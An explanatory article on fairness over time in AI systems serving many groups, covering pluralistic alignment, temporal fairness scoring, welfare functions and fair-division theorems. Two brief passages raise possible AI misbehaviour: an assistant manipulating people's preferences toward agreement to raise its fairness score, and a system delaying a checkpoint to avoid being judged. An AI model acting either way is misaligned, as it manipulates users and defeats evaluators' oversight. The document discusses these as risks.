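# Fairness over time and fairness per decision in AI systems that serve many groups

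## Why does it matter whether fairness is judged once or over time?

Pluralistic alignment is the effort to make an AI system reflect the differing values of many people instead of one averaged preference. It responds to the way developers usually tune language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model called the reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model then learns to score well on those predictions. One reward model stands in for everyone who gave feedback, however much they disagreed. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, objected that this treats human variation as noise, and they distinguished three forms that pluralism in a model could take:

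- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out every reasonable answer to a question.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whichever perspective it is told to adopt.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply all three approaches to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton response covers broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. A steered response reasons from a stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility. If the population splits 50/30/20 over the options, a distributional model reproduces those shares.

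There is good evidence that people want different things from AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 open-ended descriptions of how a model should behave, from respondents in 75 countries. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and every other value in fewer than a quarter. Some features divided respondents. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of human preferences. People also disagree about length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter responses and 24% for longer ones.

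It is less clear how much harm averaging does. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who favoured concise, detailed or technical responses and trained one reward model on all their comparisons. The model agreed with the best-served group 56% of the time and with the other two about 40% of the time. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the gap to majority dominance, but each group had 20 raters, so group size alone cannot explain it. The model's overall accuracy on two-way choices was also only 46.9%, below the 50% expected by chance. The simulation is better evidence that a single reward model can serve groups unequally than that it favours the largest group.

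An evaluator can judge an AI system's answers one at a time, a day at a time, or all together. The choice matters because one decision often satisfies only some of the people it affects, and later decisions can make up for that, as Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith point out in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024). They call a system that reflects different people's values at different times temporally pluralistic.

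### Twelve prompts and three groups

Suppose that 12 people share an assistant. Six want concise answers, four want detailed ones and two want cautious ones. Over time they give it 12 prompts, and it gives everyone the same answer to each prompt, in one style. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) uses these proportions for a group of annotators who rank candidate responses, after which one response per prompt is chosen as a target for further training. The table shows three ways to allocate the 12 answers.

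| Rule | Concise (1/2 of users) | Detailed (1/3) | Cautious (1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular style every time | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| In proportion to group size | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Equal split between groups | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first row pleases the most people at every step. Counting one point each time a user gets their preferred style on a prompt, it scores 72 out of a possible 144, compared with 56 for the proportional sequence and 48 for the equal split. But the same six users get their preferred style every time. Teh (2026) points out more generally in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* that choosing the best-supported option in each round can leave a sizeable minority with nothing over the whole horizon (the total number of rounds). If the groups were 40%, 30% and 30% of the users, the same rule would shut out a majority of 60%.

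Three standards of fairness give different verdicts on such sequences.

Per-response fairness requires every output to treat the groups fairly. Here no answer can do that, because each style suits one group and fails the other two. The assistant could give an Overton-style response that opens with a summary, continues with the detail and ends with the caveats, but it would be too long for the users who wanted concision.

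Per-round fairness applies to a batch of decisions, such as one day's, and ignores what happened in other batches. If the 12 prompts arrive six a day, the assistant can give three concise answers, two detailed ones and one cautious one on each of two days, and both days are proportional. If they arrive three a day, the exact daily shares are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which no selection of whole answers can match. So the size of the batch partly determines whether anyone can meet the standard. (In most voting models a round holds a single decision, and per-round fairness then becomes per-response fairness.)

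Cumulative fairness depends only on the total over the whole period. It allows a system to give six concise answers on Monday, then four detailed and two cautious ones on Tuesday. The total of 6/4/2 is exactly proportional, even though half the users got nothing they wanted on Monday. Whether that is acceptable depends on how interchangeable the prompts are. For example, a user who prefers cautious answers and asked their only medical question on Monday gains little from the cautious answers given on Tuesday.

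The example also assumes that preferences stay fixed, but real preferences change. Hazon and colleagues note that annotators who agree on one prompt may not agree on the next, so a "group" may exist for some decisions and not for others.

### Equality between groups and proportionality to size

The second and third rows of the table are both attempts to be fair over time, one based on proportionality and the other on equality between groups. Under proportionality, a group's influence follows its size. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) write in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a group that makes up x% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least x% of the decisions. They allow for weights, since a system may affect some people far more than others. Under equality between groups, every group gets the same regardless of its size.

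The case for equality is easy to see from one user's position. In the 4/4/4 sequence, all 12 people get four answers that suit their taste. In the 6/4/2 sequence, a person who likes concise answers gets six and a person who likes cautious ones gets two, only because the second person's taste is less common.

However, an equal split depends heavily on who draws the boundaries. If three of the six concise users like bullet points and three like plain prose, they could be counted as two groups. The equal split would then become 3/3/3/3, and concise answers would take six of the 12 places instead of four, even though no one's preferences about concision had changed. Proportional shares avoid this problem because each of the two new groups has a quarter of the users and gets three answers, for the same total of six as before. An equal split would also give a group of one person as many answers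 as a group of a million. It looks most defensible when the groups are settled in advance for some independent reason, as with legally protected characteristics, and least defensible when an analyst infers them from tastes.

### Shared decisions, divisible benefits and personal answers

The decisions discussed so far have been shared ones, where everybody gets the same answer. An AI system can also hand out other things.

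Shared decisions arise in deployed products. In *One Assistant, Many Memories*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 50 real group chats, with about 80,000 messages in all. The assistant had to produce one response for the whole group. In one chat, nine people planning a trip moved their departure from May 1 to April 30, and one of them asked for a window seat. The assistant then had to post a single reminder about tickets and costs. With the full chat history available, scores on such requests were 0.505 when the response depended on one remembered fact and 0.303 when it depended on conflicting facts. The benchmark measures how well an assistant uses a group's history, but not whose wishes prevail from one request to the next.

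Some conflicts between users don't call for a fair split. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on requests from several users at once and found that leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when the requests clashed. In their instruction-following test, rank determined the right priority, so a chief executive's order to halt a project overrode an engineer's request to continue it. Fairness over time becomes relevant when no such ranking settles the conflict.

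Divisible benefits are made up of items that each go to one party and not to another. Economists call these items private goods. Bachmann and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps school students find university courses. A place in the answer benefits only the university named, and if the chatbot repeatedly leaves out a university with suitable courses, that university has a complaint about its treatment over time.

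Proportionality affects individuals differently depending on whether groups are dividing private items or sharing answers. If three groups of six, four and two people divide 12 private items in proportion to their size, each person can have exactly one, so proportional shares are also equal shares per person. With shared answers, proportional shares are no longer equal per person, because all six users who prefer concise answers benefit from every concise answer.

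A single choice can both allocate a private good and make a shared decision. When a platform picks a creator to feature each day, the exposure is a private good for the creator, and the choice of whom to feature is a shared decision for the audience. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) show in *Fair Public Decision Making* that dividing private goods is a special case of making shared decisions. They treat each good as an issue with one option per person, where each option benefits only the person it names. An impossibility proved for goods therefore carries over to shared decisions in general, provided the fairness notion makes sense in both settings.

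Personal answers remove much of the conflict. If each of the 12 users gets a separate reply, all of them can have their preferred style on all 12 prompts. In the survey data of Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 12% asked for some form of customisation, by context or by user, and about 1% objected to personalisation. But the system may still serve some people worse than others. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) defines first-person fairness as fairness toward the user who makes the request, as opposed to third parties such as job candidates under assessment. It examines whether a chatbot treats users differently according to the demographic associations of their first names. Wu and Bodhwani keep personalisation separate from pluralistic alignment because predicting one user's preferences accurately does not show that a system covers the range of views in a population.

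### Envy-freeness and proportionality

In economics, an allocation is envy-free if no one prefers what another person received to what they received themselves. When two people want the same item, whoever goes without it envies the other, so no envy-free allocation exists. If the same situation arises the next day and the other person gets the item, the two-day sequence is envy-free overall, although neither day is envy-free by itself. Igarashi, Lackner and colleagues (2023) use this case in *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* to distinguish fairness over time from fairness in each decision.

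Envy-freeness also suits personalized answers. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (2021) proposes that users should prefer their own recommendations to anyone else's. Under the rival criterion of equal satisfaction, when some users are harder to please, the system can achieve equality only by serving the others worse. Envy-freeness avoids this problem and does not require comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

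Envy has no clear meaning when a decision is shared. Suppose Alice likes Italian food, Bob likes Indian, and they are going out to dinner together. Conitzer and colleagues point out that if the pair choose Indian, Alice gains nothing by trading places with Bob, because she would still be eating the same meal.

Proportionality requires that each of *n* people get at least 1/*n* of the value they would get if every decision went their way. Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing a restaurant and a film, and they disagree about both. Alice wants Italian food. Each of them values a favourable choice at 1 and an unfavourable one at 0. The most either could get is 2, so each has a proportional share of 1, and an Italian dinner followed by Bob's film gives both of them exactly that. If they were choosing only the restaurant, each share would be 1/2 and one of them would get 0, so no choice would be proportional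 without the second decision.

When people divide private goods and value a bundle at the sum of its items' values, envy-freeness implies proportionality. If you like your bundle at least as much as each of the *n* bundles that make up the whole, yours must be worth at least 1/*n* of the whole to you. The converse fails with three or more people. With three, for example, you might value your own bundle at a third of the total and someone else's at half.

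However, proportionality for individuals is weak protection for groups. In the 12-prompt example, each user's proportional share is one of the 12 answers. Ten concise answers, one detailed and one cautious would satisfy every individual claim, even though four of the 12 users want detail. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) therefore extends the guarantee to coalitions: if half of the people want exactly the same things, they should get at least half of the value they would get if they decided everything. Applying that reasoning to all three groups rules out a 10/1/1 split and leads to 6/4/2.

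### Three bodies of research

Research on fair division studies how to allocate goods and chores to particular people. It provides standards such as envy-freeness and proportional share, and theorems about when a sequence of allocations can meet them. Research on voting over time instead looks at how well groups are represented across many rounds of shared decisions, each typically with one winning option.

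Both usually take the people and their preferences as given. A third body of work, on fair machine learning with feedback, studies decisions that change the people they affect and therefore later decisions. If the two cautious users give up on an assistant that never suits them, ten users remain, six who prefer concise answers and four who prefer detailed ones. An assistant that divides its answers between those two groups in proportion to their size will then pass a test of proportionality. Klassen and colleagues raise a related worry that less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give an AI system an incentive to manipulate people toward agreement.

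## How can fairness over time be defined exactly?

Per-response, per-round and cumulative fairness differ in what they count and in when they count it. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, treat these as separate choices, so that a single formula covers all three standards. They start from a history, meaning everything a system has done so far and the situations that resulted. Three functions then turn the history into a fairness score:

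- The status function U gives each party a number for how well it has fared up to a given moment. The number could be the doses of vaccine a country has received, or the amount of envy a person feels.
- The filter B picks the moments of judgement. It equals 1 at those moments and 0 at all others.
- The extended aggregation function Wₑₓ combines the parties' numbers from all the chosen moments into one score. Higher scores are fairer.

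If B picks *k* moments, and h₁, h₂, …, hₖ are the histories up to each of them, then

score = Wₑₓ(U(h₁), U(h₂), …, U(hₖ)).

In the paper's running example, three children share 24 doughnuts. Let U count the doughnuts each child has had, let B select only the end, and let Wₑₓ be 1 if the three counts are equal and 0 otherwise. Then an allocation of 8, 8 and 8 scores 1, and one of 6, 8 and 10 scores 0. An observer who saw only the last doughnut handed out could not tell which allocation had occurred. For this reason, Alamdari and colleagues call fairness over time non-Markovian, meaning that the present state does not contain everything about the past that matters for what follows. A system that acts fairly over time therefore needs some memory, and much of their paper is about what it should remember.

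A system that acts partly at random could produce many histories. Its score is the average of their scores, weighted by how likely each history is. If a coin toss decides which of two children gets all 24 doughnuts, each child gets 12 on average, but the score is still 0 because the split is unequal in both possible histories.

### Long-term, periodic, anytime and bounded fairness

Different choices of B give four kinds of fairness. Long-term fairness must hold only at the final moment. Periodic fairness must hold every *p* steps, such as once a month, and anytime fairness is the special case where *p* is 1. Bounded fairness must hold whenever the history meets some condition, for example each time another million doses have gone out.

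Long-term fairness is the same as cumulative fairness if U is a running total. Periodic fairness with a running total differs from per-round fairness, because the total carries over what happened in earlier rounds. To get per-round fairness, U has to start again from zero in each round:

| Standard | What U counts | When B judges |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response | The latest response only | After every response |
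| Per-round | Decisions in the current round | At the end of every round |
| Cumulative | Everything so far | At the end of the horizon |
| Anytime | Everything so far | After every decision |

These standards are requirements, whereas the formula gives a score. The formula can express a requirement if Wₑₓ scores the whole history by its worst judged moment, so that a single unfair round makes the history fail. If Wₑₓ is a sum or an average, good rounds can make up for bad ones.

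### Two ways to deliver 80,000 doses

Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the difference with two plans for giving countries A and B 40,000 vaccine doses each. The more economical plan sends 20,000 doses a month to A for two months, then 20,000 a month to B for the next two. The other plan sends each country 10,000 doses a month for four months.

Let U be each country's running total of doses, in thousands, and let the score at any moment be minus the gap between the two totals. The paper scores a simulated bank the same way, using the difference in the number of loans it has given to two groups. Under long-term assessment, both plans score 0, the best possible result. Under monthly assessment, the first plan's gaps are 20, 40, 20 and 0, which sum to 80, so it scores −80. The second plan has no gap in any month and scores 0.

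The monthly assessment is better if early doses prevent illness that later doses can't undo. COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID-19 vaccines, had a goal of this kind, which was for participating countries to progress at the same rate. Its allocation algorithm took past deliveries as an input.

### Can a later advantage make up for an earlier disadvantage?

Now suppose each monthly shipment of 20,000 goes to one country, in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. Both orders produce monthly gaps of 20, 0, 20 and 0, so both score −40. But A is ahead both times in the first order, while each country is ahead once in the second.

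The score misses this because it is what Alamdari and colleagues call timepoint-first. A timepoint-first score reduces the parties' statuses at each moment to one number, then combines those numbers across time. It might add them up, average them, discount the later ones or keep only the worst. If the first step treats the parties alike, a lead of 20,000 for A produces the same number as a lead of 20,000 for B, and the second step cannot recover who was ahead. With two parties, this can be avoided by recording A's leads as positive and B's as negative. Any such coding becomes contrived with many parties, so Alamdari and colleagues say only that it is "awkward" to recover the wronged party from a single number.

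Their alternative keeps a separate account for each party. The unfairness to party *i* at time *t* is

Uᵢ(t) − the average status of all parties at time t.

A negative result means the history so far is unfair to *i*, and a positive result means it unfairly favours *i*. Adding up the results for all moments gives the overall unfairness to *i*, in which positive and negative results can cancel. One possible Wₑₓ squares each party's total, adds the squares and negates the sum.

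In the order A, B, A, B, country A's monthly figures are +10, 0, +10 and 0, which total +20. Country B's total is −20, so the score is −(20² + 20²) = −800. In the order A, B, B, A, country A's figures are +10, 0, −10 and 0. Both countries' totals are zero, so the score is also zero.

| Delivery plan | Final gap | Monthly gaps, summed | Individual unfairness, U = running total | Individual unfairness, U = that month's doses |
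|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0 | −80 | −3,200 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B | 0 | −40 | −800 | 0 |
| A, B, B, A | 0 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 each, every month | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns use the same Wₑₓ and differ only in U. If U counts only the current month's doses, even the plan that serves A first is perfectly fair, because B's two good months cancel its two bad ones. If U is a running total, B has to spend as long ahead as it spent behind for the plan to be fair. The running total seems closer to what people usually mean by making up for a delay, since B never gets anything extra for waiting under the plan that serves A first.

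Comparing each party with the average assumes that all parties are entitled to the same status. If A had twice B's population, U would have to count doses per person. The measure also doesn't penalise waste, so a programme that delivered no vaccine would get a perfect score because both countries would have received none.

### Utilitarian, Rawlsian and Nash welfare

Social welfare functions consider both how much people get and how it is distributed. Alamdari and colleagues list three well-known ones. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of everyone's status, Rawlsian welfare is the status of the worst-off person, and Nash welfare is the product of all the statuses.

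They come apart on the earlier example of 12 prompts and 12 users (six concise, four detailed, two cautious). Let each user's status be the number of answers in their preferred style:

| Concise / detailed / cautious answers | Utilitarian | Rawlsian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 0 / 0 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 / 4 / 2 | 56 | 2 | 47.8 million |
| 4 / 4 / 4 | 48 | 4 | 16.8 million |

Each function is highest for a different row, and no other division of the 12 answers gives a higher value for that function. Utilitarian welfare is highest when every answer uses the most popular style, Rawlsian welfare when the answers are split equally between the styles, and Nash welfare when each style's share is proportional to the size of its group. Nash welfare is zero if any user gets nothing, which rules out the first row, but it also depends on group size because the six concise users contribute six of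 the 12 numbers in the product.

That result depends on giving every person an entry in U. With one entry per group, the Nash scores become 0, 48 and 64, and the equal split has the highest. So whether proportionality or equality is favored can depend on whether U lists people or groups, a choice that comes before the choice of welfare function. This choice also matters in practice. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) measured fairness over time in hiring and fraud-detection scenarios, and found that fairness to groups and fairness to individuals do not necessarily imply one another.

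### Temporal pluralism

Klassen and colleagues extended this framework from distributing goods to aligning AI systems with people's conflicting values. They kept U, Wₑₓ and B, and renamed the combination a temporal pluralism scheme. A high score now means a system has reflected different people's values well over time.

Klassen and colleagues' simplest proposal is that each person should be satisfied a fair fraction of the time. A distributionally pluralistic model already comes close to this if people query it repeatedly. But they see a case for more structure, such as taking turns, because some periods may matter more than others and a decision today can limit whom the system can satisfy tomorrow.

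One example is an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends who often eat together. U counts how many times each friend has eaten at their preferred type of restaurant, and B marks the moments after every ten restaurant visits. Wₑₓ is the Nash product of all the friends' counts at all of those moments, as though each friend at each moment were a separate person. A good score therefore requires variety along the way as well as in the final total.

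The arithmetic is easier in the version on Klassen and colleagues' conference poster, which has three friends and a judgement after every dozen visits. Two of the friends share a preference and the third has a different one. Let's say that two like pizza and one likes sushi, and compare three schedules for 24 dinners:

| Pizza / sushi, first dozen | Pizza / sushi, second dozen | Nash product after 12 | Nash product after 24 | Score |
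|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 4 | 8 / 4 | 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 | 16 × 16 × 8 = 2,048 | 524,288 |
| 10 / 2 | 6 / 6 | 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 | 2,048 | 409,600 |
| 12 / 0 | 4 / 8 | 12 × 12 × 0 = 0 | 2,048 | 0 |

The three schedules would score equally in a long-term assessment. They score differently when judged at the mid-point, and the third schedule's score stays at zero no matter how many sushi dinners follow.

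Judging after every dinner would make the scheme useless, because after the first one at least one friend has never had their preferred food, so the product is zero whatever the assistant books later. Klassen and colleagues warn that a high anytime score may be difficult or impossible to achieve, depending on Wₑₓ. In their doughnut simulation, Alamdari and colleagues avoided zeros by adding 1 to every count before multiplying.

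### Preferences that change, and preferences about order

The restaurant example assumes that tastes are fixed and that only the number of good dinners matters. Klassen and colleagues question both assumptions.

If the third friend stops liking sushi, someone has to decide whether U should follow the old preference or the new one. The assistant may also have caused the change. If it persuaded the third friend to like pizza, twelve pizza dinners would score 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 at the first judgement, nearly seven times the 256 that the best schedule achieved when tastes differed. Klassen and colleagues worry about this incentive to make people more alike, although they raise it as a possibility and do not show a system acting on it.

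*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) addresses the first half of the problem, how a system can keep up when values change. It represents each person's preferences as a weighted mixture of a few shared reward functions. A "jury" of these personal models ranks the candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. When values shift, developers ask new people a small set of questions, estimate only their weights and add them to the jury, which takes far fewer resources than retraining. Freedman tested the method on simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. However, the jury votes on each response without regard to earlier votes, so the same minority could lose every time even if the system tracked the society's values closely.

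People can also have preferences about the order of events. One diner may want dessert after the main course and another may want it first, even though a count of desserts would be the same for both. The framework can represent such preferences because U may depend on the whole history. One way to write them down is a reward machine, a small diagram of states that gives a reward only if events happen in the right order. In this example, a social convention about when to serve dessert might work better than any score.

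Later papers have mostly discussed temporal pluralism without testing it. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) cites it to support the view that alignment is a continuing process. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) compares it with a problem in evaluation, where a scoring rubric that is pluralistic for one population of evaluators may not be for another. The paper leaves that problem unresolved. The framework in Wu and Bodhwani's review from October 2026 still includes only the Overton, steerable and distributional forms. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) addresses a closely related concern. It judges fixed rules for ranking options by how they treat voters over a whole sequence of decisions, since a rule in constant use may repeatedly override the same viewpoints. *Remembering to Be Fair Again* (Nagy, Chanchu and colleagues, 2025) is a reproduction study of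 the original fairness paper, but the original paper's simulations were about doughnuts and loans, so the restaurant assistant remains a thought experiment.

### What the framework leaves undecided

The framework requires evaluators to state their choices but leaves those choices to them. Alamdari and colleagues say they have "only scratched the surface" of the possible scoring functions, and want experts in each field of application to help choose among them. Klassen and colleagues suggest studying the methods people already use to share things over time, such as queues and turn-taking.

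Choosing U means deciding who counts as a party, whether their entitlements are equal, and whether their status is a running total or resets each round. It also requires a common scale. A count of preferred dinners treats a friend who mildly prefers sushi the same as one who can't stand pizza.

For Wₑₓ, the order of the steps can matter as much as the welfare function. Suppose a plan delivers to A for two months and then to B, and U is each month's doses. Taking the smaller delivery in each month and adding these up gives the plan a score of 0. Adding up each country's deliveries first and then taking the smaller total gives it 40, the same as the plan with equal monthly shipments. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) lists several ways of combining welfare across time and treats the choice among them as an open problem. A planner could add up the results or look only at the worst stage. If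 periods have no common scale, a product may suit better than a sum, because doubling all the figures for one period would leave the product's ranking of plans unchanged. A society might also want to discount or ignore the distant past.

When a system is judged matters because it can be unfair between judgements. An evaluator who checks every two months will find the order A, B, A, B perfectly even, but one who checks every month will find it uneven. Under bounded fairness, the system may also influence when it is judged. If an evaluator checks after each million doses, a distributor that has favoured one country can delay the check by holding back the shipment that would complete the million. If the score is a sum of penalties, reaching fewer checkpoints also improves it. This is one reason Alamdari and colleagues compare summed scores only between histories of equal length.

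## Does fairness in every round add up to fairness overall?

Exact fairness in every round adds up to fairness overall if the value of a collection is the sum of the values of its items. If you like what you receive each day at least as much as what anyone else receives, then you also like your total at least as much as anyone else's. Igarashi and colleagues prove this for both envy-freeness and proportionality. Fairness overall does not guarantee fairness in every round, as their earlier example of two people taking turns with one item shows.

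The argument depends on the total value of what you receive being the sum of its value in each round. Suppose you and a colleague each get a left shoe on Monday, and on Tuesday you get another left shoe and your colleague gets a right one. A single shoe is useless, so you have no reason to envy what your colleague gets on either day taken alone, but your colleague ends up with a pair and you don't.

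Indivisible items seldom allow exact envy-freeness in every round, but repetition makes it easier to achieve overall. Suppose the same items come up every round and the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of people. Igarashi and colleagues point out that people can then divide the items in any way in the first round and pass the bundles around in a circle. With three people and six rounds, each person holds each bundle twice. With any other number of rounds, even proportionality may be impossible. If two people want the same item and it comes up three times, one of them will get it at most once, although a proportional share would be one and a half times.

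Equal turns can also be wasteful. Suppose three flatmates have one small chore and one big chore to assign each week for three weeks. Two of them find the big chore three times as bad as the small one, while the third finds both equally bad. The only envy-free schedule has everyone do each chore once. But if the third flatmate swapped a small chore for the first one's big chore, the first would be better off and nobody would be worse off. The second flatmate would then envy the first, who would have only small chores. Igarashi and colleagues use a general version of this example to show that with three or more people, there may be no schedule that is both envy-free and Pareto-optimal (no change could help someone without hurting someone else).

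### How small allowances accumulate

Exact fairness is often impossible when items can't be divided, so most theorems use approximate standards. An allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1) if any envy disappears once you remove one item from the envied bundle. A weaker standard, proportionality up to one good (PROP1), is met if each of *n* people would have at least 1/*n* of the total value, by their own valuation, after receiving one more item.

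An allocation can satisfy EF1 and PROP1 in every round and still fail both overall. If a platform features one of two creators, A or B, each day and always picks A, each day satisfies EF1, because B would have nothing to envy if A's slot that day were removed. But after 30 days, A has had 30 slots and B has had none. EF1 now fails because removing one of A's slots still leaves 29, and PROP1 fails because B's fair share is 15 slots and one more would give B only 1.

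Manurangsi and Suksompong (2026) give the general rule in *Two Fish with One Net*. If removing c₁ goods ends the envy on day 1, removing c₂ ends it on day 2, and so on, then removing c₁ + c₂ + … goods is enough to end it for the whole period. So if each of 30 days is EF1, the whole period is guaranteed to be envy-free only up to 30 goods. The example of the platform that always picks A shows that daily EF1 alone cannot guarantee anything better.

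An allocation can also be fair overall but unfair in every round. Suppose the platform has two equally valuable slots a day, and gives both to A on day 1 and both to B on day 2. The total is exactly envy-free, but neither day is EF1, because the group with no slots that day would still envy the other if one of the other's slots were removed.

Giving each creator one slot a day would avoid both problems. Such a schedule is harder to find when the items differ from day to day and people value them differently.

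### Fairness per day, overall and up to each day

In *Temporal Fair Division*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2024) ask how fair a planner could be if it knew in advance which goods would arrive each day and how much everyone would value them. They call per-round fairness "per day" and cumulative fairness "overall". Anytime fairness, which they call "up to each day", judges the running total at the end of every day.

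Fairness up to each day implies fairness overall, because fairness up to the last day is fairness overall. Fairness per day neither implies the other two nor follows from them. A planner can easily achieve EF1 per day by treating each day as a separate problem, or EF1 overall by treating all the goods as one problem, but achieving both with the same allocation is difficult.

The strictest approximate standard in the paper is SD-EF1 (SD stands for stochastic dominance), which requires EF1 to hold for all numerical values that fit each person's ranking of the goods. Suppose two people, A and B, both value four goods at 4, 3, 2 and 1. If A gets the best two, B's bundle is worth 3, and A's is also worth 3 without its best item, so the allocation is EF1. If the values were 10, 9, 2 and 1, the ranking would be the same, but A's bundle would be worth 9 without its best item and B's only 3, so the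 allocation would not be EF1. SD-EF1 depends only on the ranking, so it rules out this allocation in both cases.

Leaving ties aside, SD-EF1 is a counting rule. Among your top two goods, your top three and so on, anyone else may have at most one more than you. It suits systems that have data on how people rank things but not on how strongly they feel, which is often the case when people have only compared pairs of responses.

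The table summarises what Cookson and colleagues found. SD-PROP1 is PROP1 for any values that fit the ranking.

| Setting | Always possible | Cannot be guaranteed | Left open in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of people, any goods | SD-EF1 per day with PROP1 overall | EF1 up to each day, with three or more people | EF1 per day with EF1 overall |
| Two people | SD-EF1 per day with EF1 up to each day | EF1 per day with SD-EF1 overall | – |
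| Everyone ranks the goods alike | SD-EF1 per day with SD-EF1 overall | SD-EF1 up to each day | EF1 up to each day |
| The same goods every day | SD-EF1 per day with SD-PROP1 overall | SD-EF1 up to each day | EF1 up to each day; SD-EF1 both per day and overall |

The result in the first row comes from turning each day into a sequence of picks. Cookson and colleagues first pretend that everyone ranks the day's goods the same way, so that each good becomes a position, such as best or second best. They divide each day's positions into consecutive blocks of *n*. A theorem by Biswas and Barman lets them hand out the positions from all the days so that the total is EF1 and nobody gets two positions in the same block. Each position then becomes a turn, at which its holder picks their favourite of the day's remaining goods.

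Every day is SD-EF1 because the turns are spread evenly. Everyone also gets goods they value at least as much as their positions. But other people's bundles may have become more attractive too, so replacing the positions with the real goods can break EF1 overall. PROP1 still holds because it compares a person's bundle with the total, which hasn't changed.

### Balancing envy between two people

With two people, a planner can keep both each day's allocation and the running total EF1. The method of Cookson and colleagues begins by splitting each day's goods into two bundles that would be SD-EF1 whichever person got which. To find this split, the planner links each person's first and second choices, their third and fourth, and so on, then colours the goods red or blue so that linked goods have different colours. Such a colouring always exists because any closed loop of links alternates between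 the two people's links and so has an even length. The red goods form one bundle and the blue goods the other.

The planner then goes through the days and decides who gets which bundle, while keeping a record of envy:

- If one person envies the other, the planner gives that person the bundle they prefer.
- If neither envies the other, the planner makes the allocations in the record final and starts a new record.
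- If they envy each other, the planner exchanges their bundles for every day in the record, which removes the envy on both sides. These allocations then become final too.

Suppose one good arrives on each of two days. The first is worth 2 to A and 5 to B, and the second is worth 4 to A and 3 to B. The planner provisionally gives the first good to A. B is now envious and gets the second good. But A now prefers B's good by 4 to 2, and B prefers A's by 5 to 3, so the planner exchanges them. B ends up with the first good and A with the second, and neither envies the other. The planner plans this exchange before either good arrives, so the method works only if the planner knows the future.

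Envy cannot build up within a record, because a person falls behind only on a day when they were not already behind. Removing one good from that day's bundle would then end the envy. Completed records are exactly envy-free and stay so when combined, so they add nothing to later envy.

### What knowing the future cannot fix

An allocation that is SD-EF1 up to each day does not always exist, even for two people who value the goods identically. In a counterexample by Cookson and colleagues, four goods arrive over three days, with the best and worst on day 1, the third best on day 2 and the second best on day 3.

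Suppose A gets the best good. B must then get the worst, since otherwise A would have both goods after day 1. After day 2, the top two goods so far are the best and the third best. They must go to different people, so B gets the third best. After day 3, the same reasoning gives B the second best. B now has three goods and A has one. If A values all four almost equally, removing one of B's goods doesn't end A's envy. The same argument applies if B gets the best good.

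If both people's values are known to be 4, 3, 2 and 1, this allocation is EF1 at every stage. At the end, A's bundle is worth 4 and B's is worth 6, or 3 without its best item. The impossibility therefore comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every set of values that fits the ranking.

With three or more people, it can be impossible to keep the allocation up to each day EF1, even when everyone's values are fixed and fully known. In *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, Elkind, Lam and colleagues (2024) call this requirement temporal EF1 and explain a counterexample by He and colleagues (2019), with three people and 23 goods that arrive one at a time. They show that temporal EF1 is always achievable in some restricted cases, such as when there are only two types of item, or when every item is worth either nothing or the same fixed amount to each person.

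In other cases, a planner might want to know whether a temporal EF1 allocation exists. Elkind and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard to determine for goods, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every case. For chores, they prove the weaker result that it is NP-hard to tell whether a planner who has already assigned some chores fairly can assign the rest without breaking temporal EF1. Two people can always have temporal EF1, but Elkind and colleagues show that it may be incompatible with Pareto-optimality, and that checking whether the two are compatible is also NP-hard. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out quick answers for many practical schedules.

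### What later work has added

A planner who accepts PROP1 avoids this obstacle. *Temporal Fair Division* (Chen, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that keeps the running total PROP1 after every arrival, for any number of people and for either goods or chores. For goods, the same allocation comes within a factor of *n* − 1 of temporal EF1. With three people, for example, you always value your bundle at least half as much as anyone else's bundle without its best item. For chores, Chen proves that no such factor exists with three or more people. The algorithm does not guarantee fairness within each day.

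Cookson and colleagues left open whether a planner can always achieve EF1 both on every day and overall, the combination in the first row of the table. Manurangsi and Suksompong prove that a planner can always achieve a weaker guarantee, envy-freeness up to O(*n*) goods, both on every day and overall. The number of goods to remove is at most a constant times the number of people. For a large group this is much weaker than EF1, but unlike the sum of daily allowances, the bound does not grow with the number of days.

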